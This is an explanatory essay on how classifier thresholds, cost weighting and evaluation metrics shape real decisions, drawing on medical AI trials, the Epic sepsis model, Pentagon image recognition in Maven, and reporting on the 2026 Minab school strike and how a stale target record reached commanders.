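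Chow's rule also assigns a fixed penalty to a referral, however well or badly the analyst does. A newer approach, learning to defer, adds the expert's own errors to that penalty, as *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) explains. If the analyst misses one armoured vehicle in ten and never raises a false alarm, the expected penalty for a referral is 0.5 + 9.9p, which is the lowest of the options only when p is between about 0.006 and 0.046. A vehicle with a probability of 0.1 should trigger a warning at once, because asking a fallible analyst is now worse than sending the convoy the long way round.

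### Putting the costs into the loss function

All of these methods leave training alone. The alternative is to multiply the loss for each armoured vehicle by 99, so that it becomes −99 log p, and leave the loss for other vehicles at −log(1 − p). If the true probability is q, the output that minimises this weighted loss is

99q / (99q + 1 − q).

When q is 0.01, the output is 0.5. A weighted model with the default threshold of 0.5 would therefore report the same vehicles as an unweighted model with a threshold of 0.01, provided both had learned the same probabilities.

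Engineers can get a similar effect by changing the training data. Under Elkan's formula, a target threshold of 0.01 means keeping one in every 99 unarmoured vehicles. That would reduce the 10,000 vehicles in the earlier test to 100 armoured and 100 unarmoured ones, discarding 9,800 pictures the model might have learned from.

A plausible argument for weighting is that no model learns everything, so a loss that reflects the deployer's costs should focus training on the distinctions that matter most to the deployer. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) call this the aligned learning premise in *Misaligned by Design*. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) still uses it, starting from the idea that matching the training objective to the evaluation measure should improve performance.

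Autor and colleagues, a group of economists, tested the premise on two standard tasks. The first used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 diseases. They kept the 91,324 images that had a single label, including "no finding", and trained a 121-layer neural network on 70 per cent of them. In each of four experiments, they gave one disease a weight of 99 relative to every other class. The four diseases were pneumonia, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and infiltration (a hazy area in the lung). Their shares of the training images ranged from 0.3 per cent for pneumonia to 10.5 per cent for infiltration. In a fifth experiment, they weighted each class in inverse proportion to its frequency.

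The second task used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The researchers took a vision transformer, a newer type of network, that was already trained on a much larger set of photographs. They trained it further with a weight of 99 on the hardest class in each collection, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

The researchers compared two procedures, with five training runs for each. "Weighted training" put the weights into the loss. "Ex post weighting" trained the same network without weights and then adjusted its outputs with a multi-class version of the formula above. They scaled the weights so that both procedures started from the same expected loss, since otherwise one might have learned faster only because its loss was larger.

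They then scored both procedures by the weighted loss, which is exactly what weighted training minimises. They also calculated a "classification utility", in which each correct label earns the weight of its class. A lower loss is better, and so is a higher utility. These are the averages over five runs:

| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, ex post weighting | Utility, weighted training | Utility, ex post weighting |
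|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| All diseases, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

In all seven settings, models trained with the weighted loss did worse on that loss than models trained without the weights. Leaving the weights out of training reduced the loss by 7 per cent for pneumonia, 27 per cent for cats and only 1.4 per cent for infiltration. The gains in utility were smaller, at about 6 per cent for pneumonia and zero for cardiomegaly and infiltration, because a small change in a probability often leaves the final label the same.

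Autor and colleagues use the two scores to test for two kinds of alignment. A system has external alignment if training on its loss function produces a model that, together with a rule for turning its outputs into decisions, gives the human the highest expected utility. It has internal alignment if training on a loss function produces the model that scores best on that same function. The pneumonia classifier with weighted training failed both tests, because another procedure did better on both the human's costs and the loss itself. It failed even though the engineers had written the costs into the loss correctly, whereas the résumé screener failed because the company had set the wrong objective.

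### Why weighting can weaken learning

A loss function affects both which output is best for a given probability and how much training gains by making the probabilities more informative. *Misaligned by Design* calls the first effect the incentive for choosing and the second the incentive for learning. The paper borrows "incentive" from economics as a modelling device, and here the term means how far the loss falls when the model improves.

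Autor (2026), in *MIT 14.662 Spring 2026, Lecture 3*, uses a curve to show how choosing a threshold differs from learning. Each threshold gives a tank classifier one combination of sensitivity and false positive rate, and the curve shows these combinations for all thresholds. Choosing a threshold picks a point on the curve, while learning moves the whole curve so that the classifier can find more tanks with the same number of false alarms.

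Weighting can interfere with learning. Suppose a model cannot yet tell apart a group of vehicles, half of them armoured. The best output for the group is 0.5 without weights and 0.99 with weights of 99 to 1 in favour of armoured vehicles. Suppose the model could then learn to split the group into two equal halves, one with 80 per cent armoured vehicles and the other with 20 per cent. The unweighted outputs would move to 0.8 and 0.2, and the average loss would fall by about 0.19. The weighted outputs would move only to 0.997 and 0.961, and the average loss would fall by about 0.008 (with the weights scaled to average one), less than a twentieth as much. If all the weight were on one class, the best output would be 1 for every picture, and learning to tell the vehicles apart would not reduce the loss at all.

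Making all the weights larger wouldn't solve this problem, because engineers would normally offset the increase by making smaller adjustments at each training step. The problem would disappear if the model could learn perfectly, but in practice it can't. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar assumption, that changing the loss function changes how much of a model's capacity goes into learning useful distinctions.

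The theory is less clear about rare classes. Weighting flattens the outputs over the middle range but spreads them out near zero. Between true probabilities of 0.002 and 0.05, the weighted output rises from about 0.17 to 0.84. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and most vehicles on a supply road have probabilities near zero. Still, pneumonia was rarer in their data than armour is in the running example, and weighted training did worse there too.

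Noise could be part of the explanation. Pneumonia made up 0.3 per cent of the training set, or about 190 images, and a weight of 99 would give those images nearly a quarter of the total weight. A network might then learn the peculiarities of those few patients. Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical explanation, that unweighted estimates are more precise. They object that the unweighted model should then also have done better *without* any adjustment, and it did worse. This objection doesn't seem decisive, because unadjusted outputs would score badly on the weighted loss however much the model had learned. The pattern across classes is also inconclusive. Infiltration, the most common of the four diseases, showed the smallest difference, but cats, which made up a tenth of their collection, showed the largest.

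### How far the result goes

The vehicle classifier has two classes, while these experiments had many. In earlier work that treated pneumonia as a yes-or-no question, three of the four researchers found an effect in the same direction that was statistically significant but economically small. They suspect the problem grows with the number of classes.

The weight of 99 is also high. Autor's lecture describes a study by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu of 3,199 radiologists and 4.7 million cases in the health system for American veterans. Because patients went to whichever radiologist was on call, the study could separate differences in skill from differences in how much the doctors feared a miss. On average, the radiologists acted as if missing a case of pneumonia was 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, which implies a threshold of about 0.13 rather than 0.01. Their behavior doesn't establish how heavily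 a miss should be weighted. *Misaligned by Design* gives no results for a ratio this low, but the formula suggests that lower weights would distort the outputs less.

The pneumonia utility figures are based on few patients. A fifth of the 91,324 images went into the test set, which would have included about 55 cases of pneumonia if the condition was as common there as in the full dataset. The researchers also took each run's best result on the test set, which inflates the results for both procedures. This probably matters little for the pneumonia loss, since ex post weighting did better after every pass through the training data in every run. The experiments did not cover fairness or changes in the data after deployment. The National Bureau of Economic Research published the paper as a working paper, and Autor (2026) did not list it among his refereed publications in a CV dated 27 August.

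Earlier research mostly found that the choice of where to include the costs made little difference. Elkan argued in 2001 that rebalancing the training data had little effect on two common types of classifier, and recommended training on the data as given and applying the costs afterwards. Autor and colleagues also cite a 2022 comparison in which Vanderschueren and colleagues concluded that including the costs somewhere matters more than where they go. *Misaligned by Design* makes the new claim that weighting can do harm.

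The case for weighting is stronger when the model is too simple for its task. Parra and co-authors proved that setting a threshold after ordinary training is the best solution, given enough data, if the model can represent the true probabilities. The proof does not cover simpler models, which must get some probabilities wrong, and weighting can shift their errors to cases where they cost less. Elkan described an extreme case in which one class is rare and a standard procedure for simplifying decision trees (models that sort cases through a series of questions) often cuts the tree down to a single answer, the common class. The tree then gives every vehicle the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

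For a large neural network that identifies vehicles, unweighted training followed by a threshold looks like the better starting point, even if the gain in accuracy is small. The convoy and the firing unit can then share one model, and either can change its cost ratio without retraining it. The scores can also still be read as probabilities. If the model is trained with weights of 99 to 1, an output of 0.95 means a true probability of only about 16 per cent, and an analyst in the firing unit who did not know about the weights could easily mistake it for near certainty.

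## How is success measured, and why do good scores fail in use?

Operators choose a threshold based on which kind of error they would rather have, but they also need to know how many errors to expect. Testers estimate this by running the system on vehicles that were not in its training data and comparing its answers with the reference labels. The estimate depends on which vehicles they used and how many, and a system can score very well on the test and still do badly on the road.

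### Accuracy, precision and rare classes

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. In the test of 10,000 vehicles, the system correctly reported 95 and correctly passed over 9,702, so its accuracy was 97.97 per cent. The silent system, which never reports an armoured vehicle, scores 99 per cent. Accuracy counts every vehicle equally, so when 99 in 100 are unarmoured, it mostly measures how well the system recognises unarmoured vehicles.

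Precision is a better measure of how far an analyst can trust an alarm. Of the system's 293 alarms, 95 (32 per cent) were correct. A convoy might accept two needless detours for every necessary one, but a unit that fired at all 293 vehicles would hit 198 by mistake.

Precision also depends on the traffic. If s is the sensitivity, f the false positive rate and b the base rate, then

precision = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

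The table below keeps the sensitivity at 95 per cent and the false positive rate at 2 per cent, and changes only how common armoured vehicles are.

| Armoured vehicles per 100,000 | Found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 1,800 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 100 | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |

When armoured vehicles are ten times rarer than in the original test, the same model's precision falls to about 4.5 per cent, and an analyst has to check 22 alarms to find one armoured vehicle. For half the alarms on that road to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to just under 0.1 per cent.

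Testers often collect equal numbers of each class, as in the first row, so that they have enough examples of the rare one. A supplier who did this could truthfully advertise a precision of 98 per cent to an army whose analysts would find 19 out of 20 alarms false. The army can estimate the precision it will get by asking for the sensitivity and the false positive rate and putting its own base rate into the formula. This assumes that the two rates stay the same on its roads, and they might not if the few armoured vehicles on a quiet road are hidden.

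### ROC curves

The curve in Autor's lecture, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and false positive rate on the horizontal, is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For the 100,000 vehicles in the comparison of the convoy and the firing unit, a threshold of 0.99 gives a sensitivity of 39.8 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.002 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises these to 79.8 and 0.1 per cent, and lowering it to 0.01 raises them to 98.8 and 3.4 per cent. A model that scored vehicles at random would follow the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

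Engineers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the probability that a randomly chosen armoured vehicle gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unarmoured one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model in this example gets about 0.99.

The area under the curve can't be used to choose a threshold. The convoy and the firing unit use the same model and therefore have the same curve, yet the convoy needs a threshold of 0.01 and the firing unit 0.99. The curve doesn't reflect the base rate or how serious each kind of error is, so it would look the same for all four roads in the table. About 97 per cent of the area also lies beyond the convoy's point on the curve, at false positive rates higher than either unit would accept.

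The model with the larger area can even be the worse one to buy. Suppose one model finds 50 of the 100 armoured vehicles with no false alarms, but cannot separate the other 50 from the 9,900 unarmoured ones. Its area is 0.75. A second model finds 90, with 990 false alarms, and cannot separate the vehicles any further, so its area is 0.90. The more serious error, which is a miss for the convoy and a false alarm for the firing unit, still has a weight of 99, and the other error a weight of 1. The convoy's total weighted error is then 4,950 with the first model and 1,980 with the second. The firing unit's is 50 with the first and 98,020 with the second, so the unit would do better to ignore the second model and accept all 100 misses.

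The area is still useful early in development, when nobody has settled the costs and the engineers want to know whether a model ranks vehicles well at all, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy the model.

### A pass mark fixed before the trial

A developer who sees the results before choosing a measure can pick whichever one looks best. Fixing the measures and the pass mark beforehand prevents this. The trial of IDx-DR is an example. IDx-DR is a classifier that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised it to give a result without a doctor interpreting the images. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

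Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care practices between January and July 2017. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training. The software then reported that it had detected "more than mild" disease, that it had not, or that the image quality was too poor. For the reference label, professional photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes with a different camera, and three expert readers graded them by majority vote.

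IDx, the company that made the system, paid for the trial, and some of its people were among the researchers. The trial's design limited their influence. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial and kept the company from accessing it or the results until the data were final. The expert readers and the statisticians did not see the software's outputs.

To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 per cent and a specificity below 77.5 per cent. The company had also discussed higher thresholds with the FDA in advance: 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity.

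| | Had to rule out | Higher mark | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Below 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | Below 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The FDA calls the higher pair the "performance thresholds" in its decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reprints. Both results are above these thresholds, but the sensitivity interval starts at 81.8 per cent, so the trial gives good evidence that the true sensitivity is above 75 per cent and much weaker evidence that it is above 85. Specificity is well above both the lower and the higher mark.

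The results cover 819 of the 900 people. Of the rest, 8 did not complete the procedures, 40 had no usable expert grade, and 33 had images that the software rejected. (Another part of the FDA summary gives the last two numbers as 35 and 38.) Leaving people out can make a system look better than it is, so Abràmoff and colleagues calculated the worst case for the 40 without a usable grade, assuming the experts would have contradicted the software every time. Sensitivity then drops to 80.7 per cent, which misses the higher mark, but the result still rules out a sensitivity of 75 per cent.

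Of the 33 people whose images the software rejected, 10 had the disease. Counting them as misses would lower the observed sensitivity from 87.4 per cent (173 of 198) to 83.2 per cent (173 of 208). Leaving them out seems fairer, because the device's instructions say that a patient without a result must be retested or referred to an eye specialist. In the terms of the convoy example, the system passes those cases to a person. A clinic that ignored the instruction would get the lower figure.

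Partway through the trial, the researchers sought out people with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases for measuring sensitivity, which also raised the base rate of disease. Disease was present in 101 of the 319 people recruited this way and in 97 of the other 500. The researchers had planned a statistical correction to the specificity for this, but the precision of 72.7 per cent in the FDA summary was not corrected. At a clinic where one patient in ten had the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 51 per cent.

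An almost identical version of the system had earlier scored a sensitivity of 97 per cent on a laboratory collection of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the ten-point fall partly to the novice photographers and to recruiting patients as they came, and partly to the reference labels. In the laboratory, experts had graded the same pictures as the software, while in the trial they graded better pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina. Some of the fall is therefore due to a stricter reference standard rather than worse performance, but the trial doesn't show how much.

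Whether 85 per cent was the right mark depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The FDA reasoned that a false alarm leads only to an eye examination that people with diabetes should have every year anyway, and that a miss delays treatment of a disease that usually advances slowly. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33, 34 and 73 per cent of cases, as defined by the same grading scale. Against that background, a classifier that misses one case in eight looks useful, but the same sensitivity would probably not look useful in a system that warns convoys about tanks.

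### How the FDA assesses such devices now

The 2018 decision also created a legal category for this kind of software, with rules for later products. A manufacturer must report sensitivity, specificity and precision with confidence intervals, test under the expected conditions of use, and measure how much the answers vary with the operator and the camera. It must also state in advance how large a technical change would have to be before it could affect safety or effectiveness.

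Manufacturers still run prospective trials, recruiting patients first and testing afterwards. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three such trials of a rival system, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients, though several of the researchers work for the manufacturer. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 trial of a handheld successor to IDx-DR at eight clinics. The trial's designers consulted the FDA on the endpoints and registered their plan publicly on 29 March, after they had begun enrolling patients on 3 March.

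Software updates get less scrutiny. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reports that the manufacturer tested a later version on 850 participants from the original trial instead of recruiting new ones. This allows a direct comparison between versions but can't show whether patients or cameras have changed since 2017. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can agree a plan for future changes with the agency. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each.

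The FDA's broader guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft and is not binding. Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient* summarises its testing recommendations, including test data from different sites than the training data, an analysis plan written beforehand, and separate results for subgroups of patients. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that the agency intends to finalise the guidance within twelve months.

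Much less is settled once a device goes on sale. The FDA has asked the public how to measure performance in real use. Knobbe Martens' *How to measure performance for AI-enabled medical devices* reports that the agency asked because incoming data can drift away from what the developers tested, and current evaluation methods are not designed to predict how a system will behave when that happens.

### How much testing a claim needs

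Suppose a supplier tells the firing unit that its system makes fewer than 1 error in 10,000, and offers an error-free test as proof. How large would that test have to be?

If the true error rate is e, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ, provided the trials are independent. Testers usually want to rule out any error rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time, so they solve

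(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small e the logarithm of 1 − e is close to −e. The solution is therefore about e = 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a test of 1,000 vehicles produces no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3 in 1,000. To get the bound below 1 in 10,000, the supplier needs about 30,000 error-free trials. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the supplier then needs about 47,000 trials.

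IDx-DR detected all 16 patients in its trial who had the most advanced form of retinopathy, but its true miss rate for such patients could be one in six. Although the rule's 3/n is slightly too high for so few cases, the exact upper bound is still 17 per cent.

A system's miss rate can be tested only on members of the class. If headquarters wants evidence that the system misses fewer than 1 in 100 armoured vehicles, the system has to find 300 without missing any. On a road where 1 vehicle in 100 is armoured, testers would have to watch about 30,000 vehicles go past, and on the quieter road about 300,000. In the original test, the system found 95 of 100 armoured vehicles, which is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 89 to 98 per cent.

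An army could save time by driving its own armoured vehicles past the camera, but the trials would no longer be independent. A hundred pictures of one tank on one afternoon share the same paint, light and background, so a model that gets the first picture right will probably get the rest right too. A common correction divides the number of pictures by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of pictures per vehicle and r measures how similar the outcomes for one vehicle are, from 0 to 1. With 300 vehicles, 100 pictures of each and r at 0.5, the 30,000 pictures are equivalent to about 594 independent trials. A test with no errors would then put an upper bound of about 1 in 200 on the error rate, rather than 1 in 10,000.

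In a separate study of IDx-DR, operators photographed 24 patients ten times each, and the software gave 23 of them the same result every time. This consistency is reassuring, but it means the repeats add almost no information about accuracy, because if the software is wrong about a patient once, it will probably be wrong again. The FDA's rules for this type of device therefore forbid manufacturers from treating several samples from one patient as independent unless they can justify it.

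Staged tests have another weakness that correcting for sample size can't fix. The rule of three assumes that the trials are a random sample of the cases the system will meet in use. Crews on a test range drive in the open in decent weather and usually don't try to hide. Thirty thousand trials there without an error would establish a low error rate only for test ranges. Engineers can also spoil a test by fixing the model after each error and rerunning the same pictures until it makes none, because by then the model has adapted to those pictures.

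Wrong reference labels would make even a test this long unreliable. If inspectors mislabel 1 vehicle in 1,000, a perfect classifier will appear to make about 30 errors in 30,000 trials.

### What changes between the test and the road

Some differences between test and use are easier to correct for than others. If only the base rate changes, sensitivity and specificity stay the same and an engineer can recalculate the precision. If the pictures change, because of snow or a new camera, sensitivity and specificity are no longer known and can't be calculated from the test results. The model may also have relied on a shortcut, a feature that accompanied the correct label only in the test pictures.

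An experimental targeting model that the US Air Force tested in 2021 failed because its input images changed. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports the account of Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer. The model first performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. It was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead.

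The 90 per cent figure was the model's own confidence in its answers, though people sometimes retell the story as if the Air Force had believed the model to be 90 per cent accurate. Simpson rightly found this confidence more worrying than the low accuracy, because thresholds and referral rules depend on calibrated scores. A wrong answer with a score of 0.9 would pass without review under the convoy's referral rule, but an analyst would look at it under the firing unit's rule.

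Simpson blamed the training data and said the Air Force should keep developing such systems. The article doesn't mention a retest of a corrected model. It also doesn't give the number of images or separate counts of misses and false alarms, so the 25 per cent figure is best read as an officer's rough description of a failure.

Epic, whose software manages patient records in many American hospitals, supplied a model that scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

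At the threshold examined, Epic's model raised an alert in 18 per cent of stays but missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis. Its precision was 12 per cent. Sepsis occurred in about 7 per cent of stays, so a model that never raised an alert would have been 93 per cent accurate, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Epic's.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had changed the data the model uses and its definition of when sepsis begins, and had advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The new definition suggests that the problem came partly from the reference labels, not only from using the model on a different set of patients.

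Hospitals were already using the model before this study appeared, so operators may have to notice such failures on their own. Spot checks rarely turn up misses when the class is rare. In the original vehicle test, the system passed over 9,707 vehicles, of which 5 were armoured. An inspector checking 300 of these at random would find an average of 0.15 armoured vehicles, so most inspections would find none. Watching the scores takes less work. A sudden change in how many vehicles score above 0.5 suggests that either the traffic or the pictures have changed, but it doesn't show which.

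### Recognising military objects

The running example assumes a sensitivity of 95 per cent. There is little public evidence on real military systems, and most of it suggests that this level would be hard to maintain in the field.

Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, judges that image models detect predefined categories of military equipment and people reasonably well, but are worse at telling a destroyed vehicle from a working one, or a friend from an enemy. Steckler, a former army aviation officer, interviewed specialists in the Pentagon, the defence industry and universities, including some with experience on the ground in Ukraine.

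A small drone can't carry a large computer or the battery to run it, and the best detectors that fit on such devices perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. An army that tests the laboratory version is therefore not testing the system it will use. Image quality can also be worse in use, because some units in Ukraine deliberately lower the resolution of the images a drone transmits to make the drone harder for the enemy to detect.

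Rain, dust and smoke can obscure any camera's view, but in war the enemy also tries to cause errors. Russian and Ukrainian forces use inflatable and plywood decoys, smokescreens, and cloaks that hide body heat from thermal sensors. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Deception makes performance harder to predict than bad weather does, because an enemy who discovers that plywood tanks fool a classifier will build more of them.

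Armies are also short of data. Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its driverless taxis operate, but Steckler finds nothing comparable for unfamiliar battlefields. The manager of a US Army AI project said in 2024 that the army's data was scattered and unlabelled. Armies can fill some of the gap with artificial images, but a test on artificial tanks has the same weakness as a staged test, to a greater degree. Fixing one fault can also create another. When developers trained driverless cars on data from crashes, the cars swerved so aggressively that they crashed more.

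The technology can still be useful. Steckler cites a 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones reaching their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. But these figures measure how well drones steer towards a target, usually one that a pilot has already selected, and are little evidence of how well they recognise one.

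### Where Maven's 60 per cent comes from

Maven is the Pentagon's main project for using AI to analyse images and find targets. People often say it is about 60 per cent accurate, which is the best-known figure for military recognition. That number has appeared in two unrelated reports, more than six years apart.

The older one dates from the project's first trials in the Middle East in late 2017. According to an account reproduced by UAS Vision, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time after a few days of analysing video from a small ScanEagle drone. Just over a week into the trials, after several updates, it reached around 80 per cent.

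Soldiers with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time using various kinds of images, while Maven was closer to 60 per cent and fell to 30 per cent in snow. These widely repeated figures come from Bloomberg in early 2024, and York (2024) repeated them in *NYT*, a Kyiv Independent article of 24 April.

"Correctly identify a tank" seems to mean sensitivity, the share of real tanks found, but it might not. Without a count of false alarms, nobody can calculate precision or know whether the soldiers were better at telling vehicles apart or just more willing to call something a tank. The comparison with snow is more informative, because a drop by half is large however the testers defined success.

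The figure is also more than two years old. Maven has since added general-purpose AI models, and Steckler's account gives newer numbers only for Maven's speed. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's model Claude had raised it to 5,000. A Modern War Institute (2026) paper similarly notes that algorithms can identify objects at a larger scale than people can, but not necessarily more accurately.

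Speed makes the error rate more important. If each of 5,000 targets a day depended on one label and 1 per cent of the labels were wrong, 50 targets a day would be wrong unless somebody caught them. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce one wrong target every two days, but showing that a system was that accurate would take 30,000 independent trials without an error, under the conditions of the actual war.

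## Does an accurate classifier make the decision accurate?

The figure of 50 wrong targets a day was calculated as if every label directly became a target. Usually, people and other software handle a label before it leads to any harm, and they can remove errors or add new ones.

In the original vehicle test, the classifier raised 95 true alarms and 198 false ones. If an analyst checked them all and dismissed nine in ten of the false alarms but also, by mistake, one in ten of the true ones, about 86 true alarms and 20 false ones would remain. If one warning in twenty then reached the convoy too late, about 81 of the 100 armoured vehicles would lead to a useful warning. The whole chain, from the picture to the driver's radio, would therefore have a sensitivity of 81 per cent, compared with the classifier's 95, and 81 per cent of its warnings would be correct, compared with 32 per cent of the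 classifier's alarms. Working out the chain's figures requires measuring the analyst and the radio as well as the classifier.

The chain can also start long before anyone takes a picture, with a record that somebody made years ago.

### A school with a military record

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. President Trump at one point blamed Iran, without evidence. According to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), NPR has since confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible.

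Counts of the dead in the strike on the Iranian school range from just over 150 to nearly 200. Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers, counted at least 156, including 120 children. Amnesty International gives the same figures. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, put the total at 175 or more. Some reports give Iranian state media's figure of 168 as the total, but Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives it as the number of children killed, in addition to 14 teachers.

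Satellite images show that in 2013 the school and a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an elite branch of Iran's military, were part of one compound, but that by 2016 a barrier separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school is less than 100 yards from the base, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

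How the school got onto a target list is less certain. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and most of what follows comes from people who described it to reporters anonymously.

Bloomberg's first detailed account, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, June 2026), reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a remark about them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the remark never reached commanders. Other people reviewed the same building several times over the following years, but none of them updated the database.

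The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its data by hand. A government watchdog described it in 2020 as "unable to meet current needs", but its replacement is years late. Updating such records is slow. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the military needed more than a year to update its critical targeting information on the country.

The New York Times reported, according to Middle East Eye, that officers at Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, used this outdated data to work out the strike's coordinates. The Times also reported that the targeting staff's imagery was seven years old.

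### What people expected Maven to do

Maven now combines more than 150 sources of data for commanders. Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about possible targets, but they could not explain where this expectation came from (Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026).

Palantir, which makes Maven, disputes that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has the main responsibility for data quality, but added that military users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. If both accounts are right, the staff were relying on a function that was not in the specification, so testing Maven against its contract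 would not have found the problem.

CNN's sources said that the targeting systems did carry warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of the sources said that commanders did this to save time, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. On this account, better software for detecting old records would have helped only if somebody had acted on what it found.

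The published accounts describe an old human classification of the school that nobody corrected. No public evidence shows that an image classifier mislabelled the building. Maven's accuracy at recognising objects would have mattered only if someone had run it on a current picture of the school, and the accounts of the inquiry do not describe anyone doing that. The New Indian Express also concludes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on the attack. A blog post, *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, argues that AI probably had nothing to do with this mistake.

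That may go too far, because software can contribute to an error without making it. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Earlier reports, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, said that Claude, running inside Maven, had suggested about that many. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven reduced much of the work of preparing target lists from hours of staff time to several minutes. They named over-reliance on AI as one of several causes. If a database is full of old records, a faster process sends more wrong ones forward before anyone has time to check them.

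Responsibility for the strike remains in dispute. Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, the mission said that the United States knew of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly, and that American forces had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. If the mission is right about the intelligence, the stale record was not the only reason for the strike. The Pentagon's own report could settle some of this, but in October Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November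 midterms*.

### Why more reviewers did not help

The school went through a series of human reviews. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally take part in approving a target. Officials said confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout.

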